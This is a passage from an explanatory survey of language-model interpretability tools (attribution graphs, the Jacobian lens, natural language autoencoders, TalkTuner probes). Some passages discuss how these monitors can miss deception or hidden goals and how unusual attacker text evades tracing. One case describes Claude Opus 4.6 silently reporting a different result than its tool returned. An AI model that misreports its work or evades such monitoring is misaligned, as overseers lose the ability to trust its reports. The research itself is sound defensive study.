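Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the program removes the weak ones. It ignores the signs and scales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. In the example, the absolute values total 3.5, so "Dallas" gets a share of 57% and the error node 14%. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the path's strength, and adding up all paths from a node to the output gives the node's influence. If A now stands for the table of shares, the total over paths of every length is

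B = A + A² + A³ + …

By default, the program keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. Ameisen and colleagues report how the graph changes with the setting for one prompt about an invented acronym.

| Node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
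|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes still on the graph, counting removed nodes as errors. A graph of 27 nodes is much easier to read than one of 236, but it leaves out a lot more of the computation.

### The viewer

The viewer runs in a browser and gives each token of the prompt a column, with the token at the bottom and its active features above. A node's height is its layer in the research model's graphs, and the length of the longest path from the input to the node in the Haiku graphs. Edges point upwards in both. Clicking a node displays more information about it, including a feature page like those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

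Many pruned graphs have a similar shape, with nodes all the way up the last column but only near the bottom of earlier ones. Lindsey and colleagues take this to mean that in the early layers, attention often retrieves information from earlier tokens, and that most of the remaining computation happens at the last token.

The reader can select related nodes and combine them into a supernode. For example, when the research model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three active features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's initial D mattered for the acronym, so the researchers grouped the three into one supernode. They tried several ways of clustering nodes automatically, but none produced all the groupings they needed. They did not measure how good their own groupings were and left readers to judge them.

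A finished diagram is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers change a group of features in that model and check whether other features and the output respond as the diagram implies. They usually set the group to a negative multiple of its normal activation, since setting it to zero often has too little effect. One possible reason is that the features capture only part of the mechanism.

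Some of these tests are almost bound to succeed because, with attention frozen, a feature's direct effect on the next feature follows from the same weights that the program used to draw the edge. Checking effects further along is more informative. For example, if suppressing feature A weakens feature B, researchers can check whether feature C and the output also change as the graph predicts.

### From Dallas to Austin

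Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A reader can't tell from the answer alone whether Haiku identified the state as Texas and then recalled its capital, or used a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues grouped the important features into supernodes such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". "Say" marks features that make the model more likely to output a particular kind of word. One path on the graph runs from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin", and another from "capital" to "say a capital" to "say Austin". "Texas" and "say a capital" also have direct edges to the output. "Dallas" also has positive connections directly to the "say Austin" features, a shortcut that skips "Texas".

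The researchers then suppressed one group at a time in Haiku itself. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but barely changed "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital. These results are consistent with Haiku determining the place and the type of answer separately.

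For the most convincing test, they made another graph for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. It had the same structure, with "California" in the middle and "say Sacramento" near the end. On the Dallas prompt, they then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features from the Oakland graph, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

Many kinds of damage to a network could stop it from outputting "Austin", but damage alone is unlikely to make it output the capital of the state the researchers inserted. The result is therefore strong evidence that Haiku can use the intermediate feature as the graph shows. It doesn't measure how much of the original answer came through "Texas" and how much through the shortcut. In similar experiments with places that weren't US states, the researchers sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly, possibly because those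 features fitted the original mechanism less well.

Other interventions gave less clear results. When Haiku added 36 and 59, one path handled the last digit while others estimated the size of the answer. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 and kept the same tens digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues caution against reading too much into such numbers.

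### Comparison with a stack trace

When an ordinary program fails, it often prints its call stack as a stack trace, which shows how that particular failure arose. A programmer can use it to follow the payroll program's calls back from `compute_tax` to `run_month`. An attribution graph shows how one particular answer arose, and a reader can work backwards through it from "Austin" in much the same way.

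Unlike a stack trace, which is an exact record of calls that took place, an attribution graph describes a substitute model, and the original may have reached the same answer differently. The graph also has no single line of callers. "Say Austin" receives input from several groups at once, in different amounts. Some of the input to a feature may come from error nodes, which are like parts of a stack trace replaced with "unknown code".

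Programmers choose the function names in a stack trace, but people have to work out what the features in an attribution graph mean. They can be wrong even about arithmetic, where they can check a feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it responds to adding a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9. They noticed many such errors only because arithmetic has clear answers, and they expect the problem to be much worse for features related to refusing requests.

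An attribution graph and a stack trace each record a single run, but a stack trace also points to source code that specifies what the program does with other inputs. In an August 2025 review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind call the graphs "execution traces" as opposed to general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds numbers in general. Comparing many graphs might reveal the general method, but feature splitting makes this difficult. For example, the 2025 methods paper describes twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them.

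By default, an attribution graph includes only active features, so it leaves out features whose inactivity helps explain an answer. For example, Haiku sometimes answers a question because other features have switched off the ones for "can't answer". To find these, the researchers paired prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looked at features that were active in at least one prompt from each pair.

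### How often the graphs explain an answer

Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from those successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The quarter is an informal estimate, but it is relevant when judging the method by its published graphs.

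Unexplained error is one reason for failures. Ameisen and colleagues measure it with a replacement score, the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. In a graph for "Examiner interviews are available via", the score was 0.61, so the other 39% came from error nodes. The completeness score for the same graph was higher, at 0.80, because it gives partial credit to nodes whose inputs are mostly known. Replacing the cross-layer transcoder with per-layer ones barely changed completeness but lowered the replacement score to 0.37.

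The errors can also be concentrated in unusual text. This is worrying for someone checking a model's safety, because attackers are especially likely to use such text. When Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled capitals and spelling, almost all the nodes above the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could see features related to refusal but couldn't trace them back to the request. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training.

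The frozen attention patterns cause another kind of failure. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally", which is correct but incomplete. It doesn't show how the model found the word that followed "Aunt" last time, because that search takes place in the attention pattern. When Haiku chooses 1945 from three possible years for the end of the Second World War, the graph traces its answer, "B", to a feature for the text after "(B)", but doesn't show how the model identified that option as correct.

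Tests on the research model also showed where the substitute differs from the original. On 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. When the researchers made the same change to both models, the effects one layer later pointed in fairly similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for nearby effects than for long chains of effects.

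Lindsey and colleagues report that an experienced reader can spot the key mechanisms in a graph in less than ten minutes and usually understand the overall picture within one to two hours, though testing that understanding can take longer. This is quick for a research project but slow for monitoring a chatbot, since tracing each word of a 300-word answer would take 300 hours at one hour per graph. The researchers also warn that someone using the method to look for deception or hidden goals would have a significant chance of missing them, so finding nothing should be only slightly reassuring.

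### The open-source release and the August 2025 review

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced on 29 May that anyone could now make attribution graphs for some open models. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed the software, *circuit-tracer*, as participants in the Anthropic Fellows programme. It computes graphs, displays them in the same viewer and lets users change features to test them. Neuronpedia hosts a version that needs no installation. The first models supported were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, both far smaller than commercial models.

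By August, users had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report in their review that several groups had rebuilt the method and reproduced many of the original findings. On a similar prompt, for example, Gemma 2 2B also activated "Texas" features before "say Austin" features, and it also had direct paths from Dallas to Austin. The Dallas result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to Haiku or to Anthropic's private tools.

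Goodfire's study of the small model GPT-2 found a less tidy result. The correct completion of the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" is a number above 11. The graph contained some features that promoted larger numbers only when the first year ended in a number close to 11, and others that promoted large numbers regardless of the first year. It also contained a feature that promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task. GPT-2 may use this collection of rules, or it may use a more general method that the transcoder split up because it was trained to keep few features active.

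There is a similar doubt about addition. Other researchers had found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like rotation, but the graphs show separate features for different combinations of digits. The review describes this as transcoders "shattering" a geometric structure, because their training rewards them for preserving information but not its geometry.

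The review's experiments on GPT-2 also give a reason not to judge a transcoder by its outputs alone, since it can imitate the original model better while its features account for slightly less of each answer. The researchers trained a transcoder further so that a model running on it would predict tokens more like the original. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions, a standard measure of how much they differ, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

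### Attention, longer prompts and larger models

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., July 2025) described a way to explain attention patterns through features and include the results in attribution graphs. An attention head determines how much one token attends to another by comparing a vector from each. Because each vector is a sum of features, the comparison is a sum over pairs of features, one from each token. In the "Aunt Sally" example, an informative pair would be "this word is Aunt" at the end of the prompt and "the previous word was Aunt" at "Sally".

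The number of feature pairs is a difficulty, since one head comparing two tokens with 235 active features each could involve about 55,000 pairs. Nobody had reproduced the method on open models by the time the August review appeared.

Longer prompts cause a similar problem. The Dallas prompt has about ten tokens, so at Haiku's average it would have about 2,350 active features and at most about 2.8 million edges between them. A prompt of 1,000 tokens could have 10,000 times as many edges. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues avoid computing the whole graph by starting at the output and repeatedly expanding the nodes that seem most influential. However, the review still lists graphs over thousands of tokens as an open question.

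Training the transcoder also takes a lot of computation for large models. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. One with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. The computation grows steeply because each feature needs a separate output direction for its own layer and every later layer. Kimi K2 has 61 layers, which makes 1,891 pairs of layers, counting each layer paired with itself. With 1,048,576 features per layer, its transcoder would need roughly 14.7 trillion weights, nearly 15 times as many as Kimi K2 itself.

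One alternative is to build graphs from the model's own neurons, which need no training and leave no reconstruction error. *ADAG* (2026) notes that Arora and colleagues traced Llama 3.1 8B and found a two-step route from city to state to capital very similar to Haiku's. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues found neurons clearly worse than transcoders on all their measures, even when they kept only the strongest activations. Arora and colleagues later found that neurons are about as sparse as autoencoder features, which challenges that ranking. If this holds for other models and tasks, it would remove the need for training, the most resource-intensive step in making a graph.

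### Automatic reading

Several projects try to reduce the time people spend labelling and grouping features. A LessWrong post, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, explains that its author spent several days annotating the Dallas graph by hand before looking for a faster method. In the accompanying paper, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), a language model picks out the main concepts in a prompt and writes four or five similar prompts with different names or places. The method then groups features by how they respond to these prompts. If a feature stays active when the prompt names another city instead of Dallas, it probably doesn't represent Dallas, and this is better evidence than a similarity between two labels.

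*ADAG* automates the whole process. For each unit, it calculates which parts of the prompt contribute to the unit's activation and which outputs the unit supports, then groups units with similar profiles into clusters. A language model describes each cluster's inputs and outputs. The researchers used prompts about state capitals because people had already worked out the mechanism by hand, so they could compare the automatic descriptions with human ones. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) also uses language models for labelling.

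Prompts about capitals are a sensible first test but an easy one, because the expected steps are well known and a language model could predict them from the prompt alone. An automatic reader could therefore produce a convincing account of "Dallas, Texas, Austin" while using little of the graph. A harder test would use models that researchers had trained to reach the answer by an unusual route, and check whether the reader's account described that route or the obvious one.

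## Tools that turn activations into words

Attribution graphs are slow to read, and most need a trained transcoder. Several tools offer a quicker view by translating the activation vector at one token directly into words. Unlike automatic labels, these descriptions apply only to that vector in that text.

### The logit lens

The logit lens dates from 2020. A language model computes its token scores, or logits, by rescaling the residual stream after the last layer and multiplying it by a matrix W_U. The logit lens applies the same step to the residual stream h after an earlier layer:

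logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and sorting them gives a list of likely words. The method needs no training and often gives sensible results in late layers, because the remaining layers add little.

Earlier layers, however, can represent "red" along a different direction from the one W_U uses to score "red", because later layers can copy information from one direction to another. In an invented example with two coordinates, W_U scores "red" by the first coordinate and "blue" by the second. A middle layer represents red as (0, 1), and later layers add three times the second coordinate to the first. The final vector is (3, 1), so the model outputs "red", but the logit lens decodes the middle layer as "blue".

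*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes applying the logit lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a prompt whose answer is "red" and whose unspoken intermediate step is "Mars". The logit lens listed both words in the later layers, but only fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in the first 58% of layers.

A later method, the tuned lens, trains a correction for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final prediction. This makes it good at anticipating the answer but less useful for seeing how the model got there. On the same prompt, it ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the layers, and "Mars" appeared only lower in the list.

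### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published an alternative, the Jacobian lens, in July 2026. It calculates how the later layers transform a vector, instead of training a correction to predict the output. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here, each entry is the rate at which one coordinate of the final residual stream changes with one coordinate at an earlier layer. The method has four steps.

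1. Run the model on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to its training data.
2. For each token and layer, calculate the Jacobian from the residual stream there to the final residual stream at the same token and at every later one.
3. Average these tables over tokens and passages, which leaves one matrix per layer.
4. To read an activation, multiply it by its layer's matrix and apply the model's usual output step.

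If t is the token where the change is made and t′ is that token or a later one, then

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

In the invented example, the matrix has rows (1, 3) and (0, 1). It turns (0, 1) into (3, 1), so the lens correctly gives "red". The logit lens is the special case in which the matrix leaves every vector unchanged. (For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers measured the effect one layer before the end, because including the last layer sometimes added noise.)

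The average includes later tokens, so the list can contain words the model might say further on as well as its next word. In a single prompt, the derivative mixes the model's general tendency to say "Mars" with whatever that prompt requires it to do with Mars. Averaging over many passages keeps the general tendency, but the result is only an approximation for any particular prompt.

The viewer displays the top word for each token at each layer. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through "crookedly", the top words changed from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine" in later layers and then to "seven". In the last few layers they changed to "edly", the rest of the word. The model's output contained no trace of the calculation.

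The researchers compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps. The Jacobian lens found these steps most reliably in every set, though its lead over the logit lens was modest in two of them. It beat both older methods even when the researchers calculated its matrices from only 10 passages.

The lists still need careful reading. They are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and some later lists make no sense either. They can also include loosely related words. For example, after Sonnet 4.5 had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the top words included "whale", "ocean" and "submarine", but this doesn't mean the model was considering a submarine.

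### Swapping words inside the model

A word can appear in the list without affecting the model's answer, so Gurnee and colleagues tested the words' effects by editing activations. The lens gives every token in the vocabulary a direction in the residual stream. The researchers measured how much of an activation lay along each of two words' directions, swapped the two amounts, and let the model continue with the rest of the activation unchanged.

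For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens listed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", Sonnet's answer changed from 8 to 6. Swaps like this produced the expected answer on 70% of 50 prompts in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and on 54% in Haiku 4.5.

The direction for "spider" might have worked only because it already contained some of "8". If so, swapping the animals should take effect at the same depth as swapping the numbers. It took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model identified the animal first and then used it to find the number.

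A single swap, replacing "France" with "China", changed Sonnet's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the swaps' strength. Most failures involved words that the lens had detected only weakly before the swap. Sonnet could answer these questions too, so it may be using a concept even when the word is absent from the lens's list.

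### What "global workspace" means

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to this theory, many specialised brain processes work in parallel without our awareness. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace with limited capacity, where many other processes can use it.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the directions found by the Jacobian lens have a similar function in a language model. They define the "J-space" as the set of vectors formed by adding together a small number of these directions, typically up to 25. In the middle layers, about 25 directions were meaningfully active at a time, and they never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. The model can report the contents of the J-space, keep them active when told to, and use them for different tasks.

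To test whether this small part matters more than the rest, the researchers built a separate representation of each intermediate concept from its average activations and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part carried only about 10% to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as expected on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder worked on 28%, and on 6% when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space. This is good evidence that the lens finds something the model uses for these questions, and it doesn't depend on how plausible the word lists look.

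Other tasks bypass the J-space. In an experiment with a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Sonnet changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lists for both tasks, so the lists alone couldn't show which task depended on it.

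Removing the ten strongest directions at each token across a wide range of layers reduced accuracy to nearly zero on questions with an unspoken intermediate step, but barely affected multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification. Anthropic's summary that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" is too strong, because Sonnet kept much more of its ability at school mathematics when it could write out the steps than when it had to answer directly.

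Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether language models have subjective experience. *J-Space*, an independent explainer on Hugging Face, also concludes that the results don't show whether Claude has it. For *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic invited outside experts, including the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory. Their contribution, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), explains that Anthropic's report changed partly in response to their questions. A dashboard user can rely on the swap experiments without accepting the comparison with the brain.

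The lens has directions only for single tokens, so "blackmail", which is more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, appears as "black". The researchers tried to fix this with a "template lens", which has a direction for each of about 12,700 common words. They derived each direction from the model's average activations just before it would output the word. It could display "blackmail" and "photosynthesis", but it sometimes jumped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. Even with complete words, a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are connected.

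### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a tool that describes an activation in several short paragraphs. Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related method at about the same time.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It receives the description and tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. If h is the original and ĥ is the rebuilt version, training tries to minimise

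L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

A sparse autoencoder does much the same with a list of feature activations in the middle, where this tool has a piece of text.

Training adjusts the reconstructor's weights directly to reduce the error. The verbaliser's output consists of separate words, so the error can't pass back through it in the same way, and training uses reinforcement learning instead. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and training rewards the ones from which the reconstructor comes closest to the original.

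This objective doesn't require readable text. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled strings while the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and write what a language model would need to be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbaliser and reconstructor on these summaries, then used a penalty during reinforcement learning to keep the verbaliser close to its starting style.

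They measured success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the text helps no more than always guessing the average, and 1 means a perfect reconstruction. The first stage of training typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8 for Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. So a few paragraphs of text can convey most of the variation in a long list of numbers, but the descriptions omit at least a fifth of it.

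### Claims the activation may not support

Even when the reconstruction is good, the description may contain false statements. For example, the description of an activation from a text about Korean history referred to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a source the text never mentioned. The researchers call such inventions confabulations.

Haiku 4.5 extracted claims about the input text from the descriptions and checked them against the text. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about specific details. Many false claims were still related to the subject, as with the Korean source. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly constant during training, even as reconstruction improved.

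The researchers also tested whether the descriptions contained information about known facts that the model could infer from the context, such as a user's occupation. Scores rose during training, but some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 verbaliser's improvement from 83% to 86% on a classification test. These tests show that the descriptions contained relevant information, but a language model that read the original text would probably score highly too.

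The verbaliser and reconstructor could also develop a private code in which, for example, the order of the paragraphs carries information that no human reader would notice. The researchers tested for this by shuffling the points, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so there is little sign of such a code.

Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check than claims about the input, which anyone can read. Suppose an activation contains only "the state containing Dallas". The verbaliser is a capable language model and could add "Texas" from its own knowledge. A reader would then think the original model had already identified Texas, which is the kind of step an interpretability tool should detect. The Jacobian lens is less likely to introduce this error because it only multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix.

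Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the risk.

- Readers should look for themes and be sceptical of names and quotations.
- A claim deserves more weight if it recurs in descriptions of neighbouring tokens. When the researchers compared descriptions across the last ten tokens of a text, recurring claims were more likely to be true.
- They also deleted claims one at a time and measured the reconstruction error. Removing true claims did more damage on average, but the results were too noisy to judge individual claims reliably.
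- Important conclusions need support from another method, such as an attribution graph or an experiment on the model.

Repeated descriptions across neighbouring activations are helpful but not conclusive evidence, because those activations are similar and the same verbaliser could make the same error on all of them.

One experiment gives stronger evidence about reasoning. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained code that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. They took the description of one activation in the system prompt, changed "reward" to "penalty", and ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two results to the original activation made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did. The edited text didn't tell the model which number to say, so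 the effect suggests the description captured something about the reward. However, Opus's behaviour on this prompt was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

The starting summaries also appear to affect how plausible the descriptions are. In *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, researchers trained some autoencoders that began with plausible descriptions and others that began with implausible ones, such as a claim that a baking recipe is about dogs. Training lowered the share of plausible descriptions from 21% to 7.6% in the first group and raised it only from 0.08% to 0.7% in the second.

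If accurate descriptions were by far the easiest way to reconstruct an activation, training should have moved both groups towards them. According to the post, the results cast doubt on the method's usefulness if they also hold at larger scale. Anthropic's autoencoders didn't show a similar decline in accuracy, so the problem may depend on the model or the training setup. The results are still a reason to test a new autoencoder's claims rather than rely on its reconstruction score.

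Researchers have trained "activation oracles" to answer questions about an activation, such as which language the text is in, but the results can depend on how the question is worded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording the question could change their oracles' scores by 10%. A question such as "Does the model think the user is Russian?" also suggests an answer, whereas an autoencoder describes the activation without being given a question that mentions Russian.

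### The two tools on similar inputs

Both teams studied how Claude plans a rhyme, using different couplets and models. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the next line, the Jacobian lens already listed "fight", and Sonnet went on to write "Prepared to face the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned word had also influenced the word before it.

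Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a line about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". From the activation at the end of the line, the autoencoder produced a description of a humorous verse, probably about a rabbit, and Opus did finish the couplet with "rabbit". But the description also quoted a heading, "Foolish poetry!", that wasn't in the prompt. The researchers replaced the description's references to rabbits, habits and carrots with mice, houses and cheese, then used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, though some of the new endings were odd.

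The list of words was easier to check and gave the researchers a precise direction to change. The description gave more context, including the tone and type of verse, but also included invented details.

A second case allows a comparison on the same model. In pre-release tests, Opus 4.6 sometimes received a wrong result from a software tool and reported the right one without mentioning the difference. For instance, one tool returned 492 for a sum that should have been 491. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Opus had already worked out 491 and was relying on its own answer, and an attribution graph supported this. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where Opus gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive.

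In a very similar case, the Jacobian lens listed "hiding" before the tool call had returned anything. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the system prompt, which described the tool calls as private. Without that context, a reader might take the word as evidence of a plan to deceive the user, because a single word can't show who is hiding what, or whether anyone is hiding anything.

### Access and computing costs

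Both tools need a model's weights, so the public versions cover only open models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced a public demonstration on 17 May. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) lets visitors try the tool on Llama 70B at layer 53 and Gemma 27B at layer 41, with their own conversations or prepared examples. Neuronpedia also hosts the Jacobian lens.

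The Jacobian lens needs no training, but someone has to calculate its matrices once. This takes a backward pass, which works out derivatives from the output towards the input, for every coordinate of the residual stream and every passage. For a model as wide as Kimi K2, 1,000 passages would require

7,168 × 1,000 ≈ 7.2 million backward passes,

each over 128 tokens and covering all the layers at once. Using 10 passages would reduce this to about 72,000. The finished matrices for 61 layers would contain about 3.1 billion numbers, or 6.3 gigabytes at two bytes each. One dictionary of a million features for a single layer of the same model would have almost five times as many. Once the matrices exist, reading an activation takes only a matrix multiplication and the normal output step.

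An autoencoder needs much more compute and covers only the layer it was trained on. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The processor-hours exclude the first stage of training and writing the summaries.

Each description is also about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. Someone with a long transcript could use the Jacobian lens to find interesting passages, then run the autoencoder on a few tokens from each. This would save a lot of computation, but it could miss passages where the relevant concept has no single-token name.

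## The TalkTuner dashboard for chatbot users

People who study models can use any of the tools described so far, but someone who asks a chatbot for travel or medical advice normally sees only its text. Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) argue in *The System Model and the User Model* that ordinary users need instruments too, as drivers need speedometers. They propose a small panel beside the conversation that shows two kinds of information from inside the network. The system model is the network's representation of its own behaviour, such as whether it is writing fiction or reporting facts. The user model is its representation of the user, which might include their age, their country or a negative judgement of them.

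The idea for TalkTuner came from a conversation Viégas had with ChatGPT, which Weaver (2025) recounts in *Inside the Black Box*. Viégas, a native Portuguese speaker, asked in Portuguese what to wear to a formal event. ChatGPT recommended a suit and addressed her as a man, then switched to feminine forms when she suggested a dress. Viégas and Wattenberg concede that a giant table of word statistics could do the same, so the switch doesn't prove that ChatGPT represents gender internally.

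Their proposal depends on two conjectures, which they call tentative and untested. The first is that neural networks contain interpretable models of the world they deal with. There would be evidence against this if a chatbot clearly adapted its answers to people's ages, but a thorough search found no representation of age inside it, or found only representations that researchers could change without affecting its answers. The essay needs only a weak version of this conjecture, because a few readable quantities that affect behaviour would be enough for a dashboard. The second conjecture is that simplified readings of these internal models help people. There would be evidence against this if people who could see a gauge, even a perfectly accurate one, judged the chatbot's answers no better than people who couldn't.

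### Reading and changing the user model

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2024) built a working version, TalkTuner, which they describe in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. It gives one of Meta's open Llama chat models a panel that displays estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

The estimates come from probes, small classifiers that each predict one user trait from the network's activations. Training a probe requires conversations with users whose traits are known, and such conversations are scarce. The researchers therefore had ChatGPT and Llama play users with different traits. Age had four categories (child, adolescent, adult and older adult), education and socioeconomic status had three each, and gender had two.

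To take a reading, the program runs the model on the conversation followed by the words "I think the age of this user is", and the probe reads the residual stream at the end. If h is that vector, a typical linear probe for the category "older adult" computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

where training sets the direction w and the offset b. If w · h + b is 1.5, for example, p is 0.82. The panel shows the probe's confidence in its estimates and updates them as the conversation continues.

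A user who disagrees with an estimate, or is just curious, can change it. TalkTuner then steers the model by adding a multiple of a probe's direction to the model's activations. This direction comes from a separate set of "control probes", not from the probes that produce the displayed percentages.

The Harvard group later extended this work to several open models. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that linear probes accurately predicted the traits of the synthetic users. They also tested the probes, with no further training, on Reddit comments by real people who had stated their gender, and the probes were right 89.5% of the time. This result is more convincing, because probes trained on invented users could have learned only how ChatGPT imitates women and men. But it covers only gender, and an invented "lower-class" user may be much more of a caricature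 than an invented woman or man.

Higher accuracy can come from an easier test. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reused the same unfinished sentence with other models, and its probes reached 100% accuracy before the second half of the layers. However, the probes were applied to users' introductions, and some of those users stated their demographic group outright.

### Information the model contains and information it uses

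A probe can succeed even if the model never uses the information the probe detects. Suppose a user mentions her granddaughter while asking for a soup recipe. The activations carry information about the word "granddaughter", and a probe can learn to associate it with older adults whether or not age affects the recipe. Heap and colleagues found that even untrained networks preserve information about their input words.

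TalkTuner's unfinished sentence makes this problem worse because it prompts the model to state the user's age. The model may then infer an age that played no part in its answer about soup. The gauge shows what the model would tend to infer if the user's age came up.

Steering, or editing a model's internal representation of the user, provides evidence about whether the model uses that representation when it replies. In their 2025 work, Chen and colleagues first measured how a user's traits affect the representation, then edited it and measured how the replies changed. Across 120 requests, editing the representation had the same effect on the replies as stating the information in the prompt. As they gradually raised the representation of socioeconomic status, the model suggested increasingly expensive items.

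The rising prices are good evidence that the models can use the representation, because damage to the network would be unlikely to push prices steadily in the direction the label predicts. The probe's own reading after an edit is not evidence of this, since moving h along w raises that reading whatever the rest of the model does. The price results also don't show how much an ordinary answer depends on the representation. For example, a chatbot might recommend shoes to match a dress simply because the word "dress" is in the conversation.

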